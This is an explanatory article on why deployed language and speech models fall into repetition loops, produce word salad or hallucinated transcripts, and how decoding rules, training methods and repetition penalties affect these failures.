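# Repetition loops and incoherent output in deployed language and speech models

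## How models generate text and speech, and what counts as broken output

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT runs on one, and many programs that transcribe recordings or speak aloud work on the same principle. Their output is usually fluent, but sometimes a program repeats a phrase until something cuts it off, strings unrelated words together, transcribes sentences that nobody spoke, or goes from clear speech to shrieking. Researchers were already describing such failures in OpenAI's early model GPT-2 in 2019, and users still encounter them in commercial products.

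### One token at a time

Models read and write in tokens. In text, a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of them. The request plus everything the model has written so far makes up the context. From the context the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule picks one token, the program adds it to the end of the context, and the calculation starts again. This is autoregressive generation. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole text as a product:

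$$P(x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})$$

The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that the program picks one token at a time and never explicitly checks a paragraph for repetition. A bad choice therefore stays in the context and influences everything after it, and a repeated phrase can make another copy more likely, an effect called self-reinforcement.

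The vocabulary also contains a special end-of-sequence token. The model assigns it a probability at every step, as it does for ordinary tokens, and generation ends when the selection rule picks it. If its probability stays close to zero, the text continues until it reaches the operator's length limit, which is why so many loops break off mid-phrase.

### Turning scores into a choice

The model's calculation first yields a raw score for each token, the logit. A function with the name softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

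$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j / T)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature. Taking the exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. A low temperature widens the gaps between the logits, and a high temperature narrows them.

Suppose the context is "She put the kettle on the" and the vocabulary has only four tokens, with invented logits:

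| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 4 | 65.7% | 86.7% |
| table | 3 | 24.2% | 11.7% |
| floor | 2 | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| moon | 0 | 1.2% | 0.03% |

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it writes "stove" at either temperature. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would produce "moon" about once in 83 draws at temperature 1 and about once in 3,440 at temperature 0.5.

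At a rate of one odd word in 83 draws, an answer that takes hundreds of draws will probably contain a few. A real vocabulary also holds thousands of tokens as out of place as "moon". Each is very unlikely, but together they can hold a good deal of probability, and Holtzman and colleagues blame this "unreliable tail" for much of the incoherence in text sampled without restriction. Two common rules remove the tail. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, so a k of 2 would leave "stove" and "table". Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.95 and temperature 1, "stove" and "table" reach only 89.9%, so the rule also keeps "floor" but drops "moon". At temperature 0.5, the same two tokens reach 98.4%, so it drops "floor" as well. Both rules then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to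 one, and the program draws from them.

With top-p, the number of candidates changes from step to step, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) explains. Many words could follow "She bought a", and few could follow "Once upon a", so a fixed k is too small for the first context or too large for the second. Deployed systems often combine the rules. For example, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, ran Google's Gemma 4 models at their default settings, a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64. However, when a single token holds more than 95% of the probability, a top-p of 0.95 leaves nothing else to draw, so sampling cannot end a loop while every repeated token stays above that level.

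### Attention and the first token

A neural network computes the logits, and in nearly all current language models that network is a transformer. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates those lists layer by layer. Attention moves information between tokens. To update a token's list, each of many "attention heads" scores that token and the ones before it, converts the scores into weights with softmax, and takes a weighted average of numbers computed from those tokens' lists. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute the logits for the next token.

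Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, even when no earlier token is useful to the head. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the unneeded attention goes mostly to the first few tokens, whatever they are, and named these tokens attention sinks. In one test, they had Meta's Llama-2-13B process a book while keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory. Its perplexity, which rises as the model gives lower probability to the words that actually come next, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so their position evidently mattered far more than their meaning.

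The reason training produces this habit is less settled. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B went to the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that carries no content. They argue that this apparent waste is useful because a head that attends mostly to the marker changes almost nothing, which keeps the information in different tokens from blurring together over many layers. Consistent with this, when they removed the marker in Gemma 7B, changing one word of a prompt disturbed the other tokens much more. The sink is therefore part of how a model normally works, and Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, trace one kind of breakdown to long runs of a single token that disrupt it.

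### The same procedure with sound

Speech recognition models take in sound and output text tokens. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's Whisper, which works on 30-second segments. Its encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, and its decoder generates the transcript token by token until it produces an end-of-transcript token. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the probability of each token as $P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c)$, where $y_{<i}$ is the transcript so far, $h$ is the encoded sound and $c$ is a set of prompt tokens. Apart from $h$, this is the formula of an ordinary language model. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model", and such a model can keep generating plausible text when the sound provides little information.

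Speech generation needs a different kind of token because a sound wave has no natural boundaries at which to divide it. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a codec matches short slices of sound to entries in a numbered list, called the codebook, and can turn the numbers back into sound. The codec Mimi takes 12.5 slices a second and describes each with eight numbers, each from a codebook of 2,048 entries, which makes 100 tokens per second of speech. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) describes how Moshi, a spoken-dialogue model, uses these tokens. At each step, it takes in tokens of the user's voice and predicts both a text token and the audio tokens of its own reply. Programs that read text aloud can work in much the same way. VALL-E, one of the systems in *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025), generates audio tokens from the speech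 sounds of the text and a sample of the voice it should imitate. A wrong run of audio tokens can produce noise that belongs to no language, whereas a wrong text token is still legible.

### Kinds of broken output

Researchers often call all of these failures degeneration. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025), for example, uses the term for nonsensical or incoherent text, excessive repetition and looping. The term is too broad to be very useful, because loops and nonsense can have opposite causes.

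A verbatim loop repeats exactly the same sequence of tokens. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and selected tokens by beam search, a method that follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The model repeatedly output the name of a Mexican university: "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México/Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México/". *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) uses the term "verbatim loop", while Lazaridis and colleagues prefer "tight loop". Such loops are uncommon in good commercial systems but still occur. *LZ Penalty* (2025) includes a screenshot of one from the code editor Cursor, which was running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

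In a soft loop, the model repeats the same content while the form of the text keeps changing. Lazaridis and colleagues asked a small Gemma 4 model to list the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly right, but every entry from 48 to 88 was Volans ("48. Volans; 49. Volans"). A search for exact repeats can miss such a list because the numbers keep changing.

Word salad, the opposite of a loop, is a string of real or invented words with no overall meaning. When Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the same unicorn story but changed only the selection rule, sampling from the full vocabulary, it wrote that the animals "speak huge, beautiful, paradisiacal Bolivian linguistic thing". ChatGPT produced a more famous example in February 2024, when a user asked what a computer is. Part of the answer, which Language Log's *ChatGPT having a stroke?* (2024) reproduces, reads "a mouse of science,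 an easy draw of a sad few". Readers cannot identify the cause from the text alone, because a fault in the hardware or software that runs a model can produce similar output.

Loops and word salad also differ in the probability a model assigns them, which is high for loops and low for word salad. Holtzman and colleagues found that text from unrestricted sampling had higher perplexity than human writing, while *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* reports surprisingly low perplexity for degenerated, repetitive text. A filter that flags only improbable wording would therefore miss loops.

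Transcription hallucination is text in a transcript that matches nothing in the recording. Early versions of Whisper, for example, tended to add a speaker's name, almost always a made-up one, so a recording of somebody saying "Good morning" might be transcribed as "Anna Keller: Good morning". Radford and colleagues attributed this to the training data, in which many transcripts named the speaker even though 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals who is talking. A short round of further training on transcripts without speaker names fixed the problem. *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses "hallucination" in a different sense, for speech that departs from the text being read aloud for 20 words or more, through added or wrong words.

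Finally, speech is distorted when the sound itself breaks down. In a widely shared video, Emma, a talking avatar from the Seattle company Nuance Labs, was asked to say the letter A 100 times. According to Hindustan Times' *AI avatar Emma malfunctions in spooky video*, the letters blurred after some 30 to 40 repetitions and turned into sounds that viewers compared to screams and laughter. Weedston (2025), in *TikTok's favorite new trend?*, describes ChatGPT's voice feature stuttering and babbling in response to similar requests, with half-intelligible lines such as "Fie hundred let it shine!" A program can also get the words wrong in a clear voice. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition, Not Length*, report that when a text repeats a phrase many times, programs that read it aloud loop, stop early and say the phrase the wrong number of times.

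### Factual errors and medical comparisons

Broken output is different from factual error. A model that gives the wrong year for a battle in a clear sentence has made a factual error, but it generated that sentence the same way it generates a correct one. A reader can spot a verbatim loop or word salad without knowing the subject, but would have to look up the year to catch the error. Lazaridis and colleagues also separate the two when they count loops, so an output that passes their detector may still be incomplete or false. Transcription hallucination is harder to classify because an invented sentence can be fluent, and a reader can detect it only by checking the recording. It still counts as broken output because a transcript is supposed to follow the sound, and the invented text does not. Repetition that a user requested and the refrain of a song are not broken output.

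Observers tend to describe broken output in terms of illness, as a "seizure", a "stroke" or a "meltdown". These words are comparisons and do not refer to actual medical or mental events. In 2024, one ChatGPT user asked whether the program was having a stroke. Language Log raised the possibility of "a psychotic episode", but noted that Benj Edwards of the technology site Ars Technica thought such metaphors unhelpful. IBTimes UK's *AI Avatar 'Emma' Melts Down Into Screams and Laughter* (2026) and Creative Bloq's *Think you're talking to an AI bot?* both described the Emma incident as a meltdown, though Creative Bloq softened it to "a bit of a meltdown".

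The most serious comparison is with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers switched off chosen attention heads in seven models until a classifier, which they had trained largely on transcripts of patients, judged the output aphasic. They succeeded in 38 of 42 settings, and human experts agreed with the classifier's labels on 90% of the answers. However, the researchers assume no one-to-one match between parts of a model and regions of the brain, and they acknowledge that Roll and colleagues found the errors of damaged models unlike those of patients. They also needed a separate category, "model scrambles", for loops, stray brackets and formulaic repetition, which they treat as machine artifacts with no human counterpart. Throughout the experiment, they had to apply a repetition penalty, which lowers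 the scores of tokens that have already appeared, because some of the models looped under greedy decoding even before they were damaged.

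## GPT-2 and why repetition feeds on itself

OpenAI presented GPT-2 in February 2019 with a fluent news story about English-speaking unicorns, generated with top-k sampling. When Holtzman and colleagues gave the model the same opening and searched for the most probable continuation instead, they got the loop about the Mexican university. This was puzzling because training rewards a model for giving high probability to text that people wrote, so one would expect its most probable text to look human. Earlier models had looped too, but researchers first studied the problem closely in GPT-2.

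### Probable text and human text

Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a version with 762 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They gave it the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each selection rule. They counted a passage as a loop if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated three or more times.

| Text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
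|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 continuations | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k of 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Sampling from the full vocabulary | 22.73 | 0.22% |

GPT-2 gave the tokens in its own greedy text an average probability of about 67% (a perplexity of 1.50), compared with about 8% for human text (a perplexity of 12.38). Both averages are geometric. Beam search looks better than greedy decoding here largely because its passages get shorter as it follows more continuations.

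Measured by perplexity, the model gives human writing a much lower probability than it gives the loops, which is evidence that beam search did not simply miss better text with an even higher probability. People rarely choose the most predictable word many times in a row. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that this is a basic property of language, because speakers avoid stating the obvious. They therefore doubted that larger models with the same training objective would solve the problem.

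They also noticed that the probability of a phrase rose each time it was repeated. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones.

### How the probability rises

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this feedback systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a model about the size of GPT-2 Large on Wikitext-103, a collection of more than 100 million words from Wikipedia in which only about one sentence in 5,000 (0.02%) repeats the sentence before it. Yet when the model was prompted with a passage about a lunar crater and used greedy decoding, it wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" over and over.

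To see what drives such a loop, the researchers wrote the repetitions themselves. They took a sentence, pasted up to 100 further copies after it, and recorded the probability the model gave to each token in each copy. For a sentence of $L$ tokens, the average in copy $n$ is

$$\mathrm{TP}(s_n) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} P(x_{n,l} \mid \text{all tokens before it})$$

For example, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

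In all three sets, one earlier copy made more than 90% of the tokens more probable than they had been the first time. With further copies, the average probability and the share of tokens that greedy decoding would have picked both kept rising, then levelled off. Even random strings showed the effect, so a sentence does not have to make sense for the model to start copying it.

Sentences that were initially more probable gained probability faster and reached a higher ceiling. This helps explain why greedy decoding is so vulnerable to loops. It writes highly probable sentences, which are the most prone to self-reinforcement, and it always takes the top token, so it cannot leave a loop by chance. Sampling lowers both risks, but its chance of escaping a loop depends on how much probability the other tokens retain.

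Xu and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements do not explain why a model raises the probability of repeated tokens. Researchers have looked for the reason in the structure of language, the training data, the order in which models learn, and the network's circuits.

### Words that lead back to each other

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blamed language itself. They began with a Markov model, which chooses each word by looking only at the word before it. The following invented example has five words and gives the probability of each next word:

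| Current word | the | cat | dog | saw | near | (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| saw | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| near | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

A word's inflow is the sum of its column. "The" has an inflow of 1.8, more than twice that of any other word, because both "saw" and "near" usually lead to it. Starting from "the", the chain has a 72% probability of being back at "the" three words later. Greedy decoding produces "the cat saw the cat saw" forever, because a Markov model that always takes the most likely word makes the same choice every time it returns to a word. With sampling, the loop "the cat saw the" has a probability of 27%, and repeating it twice in a row has a probability of about 7%.

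Fu and colleagues summarized the risk of repetition in one number:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \operatorname{tr}\left(\frac{B^{2k}}{(\zeta n)^k}\right)$$

$B$ is the table of probabilities without the end marker, $n$ is the number of words, and $\zeta$ is the share of entries in $B$ that are above zero, so $\zeta n$ is the average number of words that can come next. The trace, tr, sums the diagonal of $B^{2k}$, which contains each word's probability of returning to itself after $2k$ steps. $R$ is therefore high when words often lead back to themselves and few alternatives exist. Under greedy decoding, $\zeta n$ equals one and $R$ can grow without limit. The researchers derived an upper bound on $R$ that grows with inflow, and concluded that high-inflow words cause repetition. However, a higher upper bound allows more repetition but does not show that it will occur.

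A bigger problem is that a Markov model has no self-reinforcement. In the example, "cat" follows "the" with a probability of 60% whether it is the first time or the hundredth. Fu and colleagues extended their result to models that look further back, but they assumed that departures from the Markov model are small and average out to zero. The departures Xu and colleagues measured were consistently upward.

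A direct test also gives little support for the inflow explanation. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, started 17 models from 96 random pairs of tokens and always took the most probable next token, showing the model only the latest two tokens. The paths tended to end at a particular token, often a line break. In 12 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison, this token was in the top tenth for inflow. But common tokens have high inflow anyway, and when Vera Zúñiga compared each endpoint with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, only one of the 13 had unusually high inflow. The test covers very short contexts without a prompt, so it is weak evidence about ordinary loops in long text, but a Markov explanation ought to work best in short contexts.

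### Repetition in the training data

Another explanation is that models repeat because their training texts do. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) took five collections of text, sorted the passages in each by how repetitive they were, and divided each collection into six parts with equal numbers of words. They trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. They measured repetition by rep-2, the share of two-token sequences in a passage that duplicate another one. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

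This correlation could have another cause, because repetitive passages may differ from the rest in subject or style. The researchers therefore also trained models on full datasets while hiding 60% of the repeated sequences from the attention mechanism, a method they call repetition dropout. On Wikitext-103, rep-2 under greedy decoding fell from 47.05% to 9.78%, compared with 3.56% in human text. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered it only to 38.33%. This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers changed what the model could learn about repetition.

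Li and colleagues also used their approach to test rival theories. Fu and colleagues had proposed merging high-inflow pairs of words into single tokens. In Li's tests, this lowered rep-2 to 41.91%. Merging only the pairs that also repeat within a sentence did almost as well, at 43.62%, with about a quarter as many words. Merging an equally large random selection of high-inflow pairs raised rep-2 to 52.41%. Merging evidently helped by removing repetition from the training text, regardless of the words' inflow.

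Models seem to learn a general tendency to repeat from the ordinary repetition in their training data. This would explain how a model can write the same sentence 20 times even though, by Xu and colleagues' figure, only one sentence in 5,000 repeats its predecessor. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs in Wikitext-103. About half were grammatical, a quarter were set expressions such as "pair of", and a quarter belonged to the subject of the text. When the researchers hid the earlier occurrence, the model's probability for the second one dropped noticeably only for the subject words. An article that has mentioned a "brigadier general" will probably mention one again, so copying from the context improves predictions. Repetition dropout accordingly made predictions worse, raising perplexity on real text from 21.98 to 28.26.

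The data cannot be the whole explanation, though. Vera Zúñiga compared models of similar size trained on the same collection, the Pile. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the starting pairs led to a token that then repeated forever, while in GPT-Neo-125M only 5% did. Both are transformers from the same laboratory. Larger GPT-Neo models usually arrived at the same line break as Pythia but did not stay on it. Something other than the text and the size must account for this. Tokenizers, training schedules and the order of the data also differed, but Vera Zúñiga does not identify the cause, and points out that a comparison of finished models cannot refute an experiment that changed the training.

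The evidence for removing duplicates from training data is weaker than *Circular Reasoning* (2026) suggests when it calls strict deduplication critical for preventing loops. Deduplication mainly removes copies of documents or long passages, whereas Li and colleagues studied repetition within a passage. In Vera Zúñiga's test, 43% of starts ended in self-repetition for a version of Pythia-410M trained on deduplicated text, compared with 46% for the original. This comparison is imperfect because the deduplicated collection was smaller, so the model saw much of its text a second time.

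### Copying circuits

Other researchers have looked for the mechanism behind the copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes attention heads, called induction heads, that complete patterns. If the context contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, an induction head attends to the B that followed the earlier A and makes another B more likely. This helps with names and with following examples in a prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that disabling these heads removes most of this ability.

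Induction heads offer a natural explanation for self-reinforcement. Once a sentence has appeared twice, every token in a third copy has two earlier matches, and both point to the same next token. Each additional copy adds another match. The heads match tokens regardless of meaning, so they would also explain the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues found with random strings.

They develop abruptly early in training, which fits a proposal by Guan and Huang (2023) that models learn simple patterns first. Early learning alone does not explain why the habit persists through later training. The findings of Li and colleagues suggest that it persists because copying subject words remains useful.

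In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) searched a different part of the network. Between the attention steps, a transformer processes each token's numbers in a feed-forward network, whose units are called neurons. Hiraoka and Inui collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models and compared every neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before a loop began and the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and those they plotted grew more active as the loop continued. The last layer had the most of these neurons, and a second, smaller group was in the middle layers. The researchers suggested that the middle group detects repetition and the last-layer group produces it.

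Hiraoka and Inui then tested whether these neurons cause loops. Switching them off where the text began to repeat reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Boosting them made the models loop more often. In one case, Gemma-2B was writing about kitchen sinks when it finished its current sentence and began copying sentences from before the intervention, so the neurons seem to trigger copying from the context rather than a preference for easy words. But boosting random neurons also produced many loops, which suggests that disturbing the network in general can cause them. Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30% of the problem to the neurons they found and leave the other 70% unexplained.

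The relationship between these neurons and induction heads is also uncertain. In Gemma-2B the two were concentrated in some of the same layers, but in Pythia and Llama their layers did not match well. A later survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), cites work by Doan and colleagues in which such neurons often amplify the signal from induction heads. It also describes a theory that loops occur when induction heads dominate the logits, leaving the other heads with little effect.

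### One mechanism or several

These explanations are more compatible than the debate suggests. Training on ordinary text rewards copying, copying circuits carry it out, and greedy decoding turns a modest preference for repetition into an endless loop. This account describes a single chain of causes, but *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) reports signs of more than one.

They cut 16,000 human sentences to their first 50 characters and had Pythia-1.4B continue them by greedy decoding, which produced loops in 82% of cases. For each of these "natural" loops, they made a second prompt containing only two copies of the repeated passage. The model continued both prompts with the same tokens, so any difference had to be in how it computed them.

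In natural loops, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the start. With the copied passages, the probability began low and jumped after the second repetition. Part of this gap may come from selection, because the researchers picked natural prompts that led to loops but did not select the first copies that way. Many attention heads contributed a little to natural loops, while a few accounted for most of the effect in the copied ones and some favored a token that would break the loop. Two heads were active in both cases, but in natural loops they peaked only after about two repetitions. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop can start differently from an artificial one and then, once the context contains enough copies, activate the same copying mechanism.

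The difference also affected how the loops responded to top-p sampling. After several copies, the artificial loops usually continued with the same text even at high values of p. The natural ones often kept repeating, but the repeated text changed. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model tested, both kinds relied on the same two heads, so the separation may depend on model size. The evidence for several mechanisms is reasonably good for Pythia, but the study tested no other model family. The results for the largest Pythia model are less reliable because the researchers ran it at reduced numerical precision.

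Repetition also occurs in models that do not write one token after another. Continuous diffusion language models start from noise and refine a whole passage over many steps. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that ELF, a family of such models, repeats more than people do, and traces this to the step at which the model receives its own previous estimate as input. Subtracting one component from that input lowered the share of repeated four-token sequences from 7.28% to 4.48%. Like autoregressive models, these models build on their own earlier output.

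### Training models not to repeat

An early remedy was unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next token, and unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of wrong tokens that have already appeared in the context. A stronger version has the model generate text during training and penalizes the repetitions in it.

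Xu and colleagues found two weaknesses. When they fed repeated sentences to models trained this way, the probabilities still climbed with each copy. The stronger version produced very little repetition, but its text often had nothing to do with the prompt. Their own method, DITTO, targets the climb directly. It takes a sentence from the training data, repeats it until the input is full, and adds this loss for each token from the second copy on:

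$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\left(1 - \left|P(x_{n,l}) - \lambda P^{*}(x_{n-1,l})\right|\right)$$

$P(x_{n,l})$ is the probability of a token in copy $n$, and $P^{*}(x_{n-1,l})$ is its probability in the previous copy, which the calculation treats as fixed. The loss is lowest when the first probability is $\lambda$ times the second. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a token with a probability of 80% in one copy should have 40% in the next and 20% in the one after. Half of the additional training used these artificial loops and half used normal text, so that the model would still repeat names where it should.

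After DITTO training, the probabilities fell quickly as copies accumulated. The share of repeated sentences under greedy decoding dropped from 14.50% to 2.85%, perplexity improved slightly, and human judges preferred the new text to the original model's in 84% of comparisons. When the artificial loops were only 150 tokens long, the probabilities began to rise again in longer texts.

Li and colleagues later tested several of the same methods, with a much less favorable result for DITTO. Both groups used Wikitext-103 and greedy decoding and measured the share of four-token sequences that were repeats:

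| Training method | Xu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44.20% | 32.64% |
| Unlikelihood, basic version | 28.30% | 22.88% |
| Unlikelihood, stronger version | 7.60% | not tested |
| ScaleGrad | 23.00% | 4.44% |
| DITTO | 22.00% | 28.34% |
| Repetition dropout | not tested | 2.14% |
| Human text | 1.10% | 0.28% |

ScaleGrad, by Lin and colleagues, changes the training signal to favor tokens that have not yet appeared. The groups used different models and prompt lengths, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The ranking also changes, with DITTO narrowly beating ScaleGrad in one column and doing far worse in the other, so a developer could not safely pick a method from either study alone.

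### What has changed since GPT-2

Li and colleagues tested Meta's OPT models and found that repetition fell sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters, but further increases helped less. Even the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a great deal under greedy decoding, much as Holtzman and colleagues had predicted.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on examples of requests and good answers, made a bigger difference in their experiments. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had a rep-2 of 47.79% before this training and 15.08% after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions with little repetition. Training on a more repetitive set that the researchers made from Wikitext-103 raised it to 54.10%. The benefit therefore depended on how repetitive the examples were.

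With these improvements and the wide use of sampling, severe loops became uncommon in ordinary chatbots. However, Lazaridis and colleagues showed in 2026 that they still occur in Gemma 4, and *LoopGuard* (2026) describes them as hard to escape once they begin. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that severe loops also returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought that repeatedly backtrack and check earlier steps.

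## Sampling rules, repetition penalties and the DRY sampler

Self-reinforcement makes a repeated passage more probable with each copy. Many loops run to the length limit, even though a program that draws its tokens at random should eventually pick a different one. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) assumed a loop had already begun and worked out when a model can still leave it. They found that common sampling rules often delete every alternative to the repeating token, and that several popular repetition penalties are too weak to bring one back.

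### The chance that a loop survives

Suppose a model has written a passage of $L$ tokens $n$ times. As long as the loop continues, the context is predictable, because it consists of more copies of the same passage. Researchers can therefore write the copies themselves, run the model over them once, and calculate the probability $q_{n,l}$ that the program picks the repeating token at position $l$ of the next copy. This is the probability after temperature, penalties and rules such as top-p have taken effect. Multiplying over the whole passage gives the probability of one more complete copy:

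$$Q_n = \prod_{l=1}^{L} q_{n,l}$$

The probability that a loop with $k$ copies lasts for at least $m$ more is then

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more copies}) = Q_k \times Q_{k+1} \times \cdots \times Q_{k+m-1}$$

For example, if every token of a ten-token passage has a probability of 99%, the passage has about a 90% chance of repeating once more and about a 13% chance of repeating 20 more times in a row. At 99.9% per token, the chance of 20 more repeats is about 82%. If a sampling rule raises every token's probability to exactly 100%, the loop never ends. Chen and Wang call a position locked when the repeating token is the only one the program can pick.

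### Sampling rules that remove the alternatives

Sampling from the full vocabulary never locks, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Top-p sampling with a threshold above 0.5 locks a position, leaving only the repeating token to choose from, exactly when that token's probability reaches the threshold. With top-p at 0.9, for example, a repeating token with a probability of 95% is always chosen. Top-p removes unlikely tokens to prevent incoherent text, but sampling one of those tokens is the only way to leave a loop.

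Greedy decoding locks onto the repeating token as soon as that token is the most probable one. Min-p sampling keeps only tokens with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. At a setting of 0.1, it locks when the repeating token is more than ten times as probable as the runner-up.

Chen and Wang tested how often this happens in eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia, along with some handwritten dialogue, list items and code, up to 200 times. Depending on the model, it took 5 to 71 repetitions for every token to reach 90% probability in half of the sentences. With top-p set to 0.9, in a sample of 150 passages per model, 71% to 100% stayed locked through the last ten repetitions.

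Models can still loop without top-p, however. At a temperature of 0.6 with no other sampling rule, every token can still be sampled at each position, yet Qwen3-4B looped to the 3,000-token limit in 53 of 360 attempts at structured text such as tables and lists, compared with 59 at its developers' recommended settings. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 40 and 54. A very small chance of escaping a loop makes little difference within a limited number of tokens. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced these loops to 24 for Qwen and none for Llama, but Llama then produced only 47% of the requested items, compared with 66% at the recommended settings.

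### Why the order of the steps matters

Programs that run models apply these rules in sequence, and the order affects which positions lock. In llama.cpp, an open-source program popular for running models on personal computers, the default order starts with the penalties and ends with temperature, with top-k and top-p in between, according to *Sampling args in llama-server*. Top-p chooses the candidates before temperature applies, so a low temperature cannot create a lock.

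Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library applies temperature first. A low temperature then pushes the top token closer to the top-p threshold. For temperatures up to 1, a position is certain to lock if the repeating token's original probability $q$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} \ge T \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $p$ the top-p threshold. With $p$ at 0.9 and $T$ at 0.7, a probability of 82.3% is enough. A token at 85% would therefore leave alternatives in llama.cpp but lock in Transformers. Across the eleven models, this order moved the typical start of the final lock from between 5 and 110 repetitions to between 3 and 38.

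The position of the penalties matters even more. *Sampling parameters*, the documentation of another program for running models, puts them after top-k and top-p. In a program that followed this order exactly, a penalty could not open a lock, because once only one candidate remains, softmax gives it a probability of 100% however low its logit is. All of Chen and Wang's results for penalties assume that the penalty comes first.

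### Presence and frequency penalties

The simplest penalties subtract something from the logit of every token that has already appeared. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the formula for two of them:

$$u_i' = u_i - \alpha_f c_i - \alpha_p [c_i > 0]$$

Here $u_i$ is the token's logit, $c_i$ is the number of times it has appeared, and the bracket equals one if the token has appeared and zero otherwise. The presence penalty $\alpha_p$ lowers the logit once, while the frequency penalty $\alpha_f$ lowers it further each time the token appears. OpenAI suggests values between 0.1 and 1, and up to 2 for strong suppression, but warns that high values can noticeably reduce quality.

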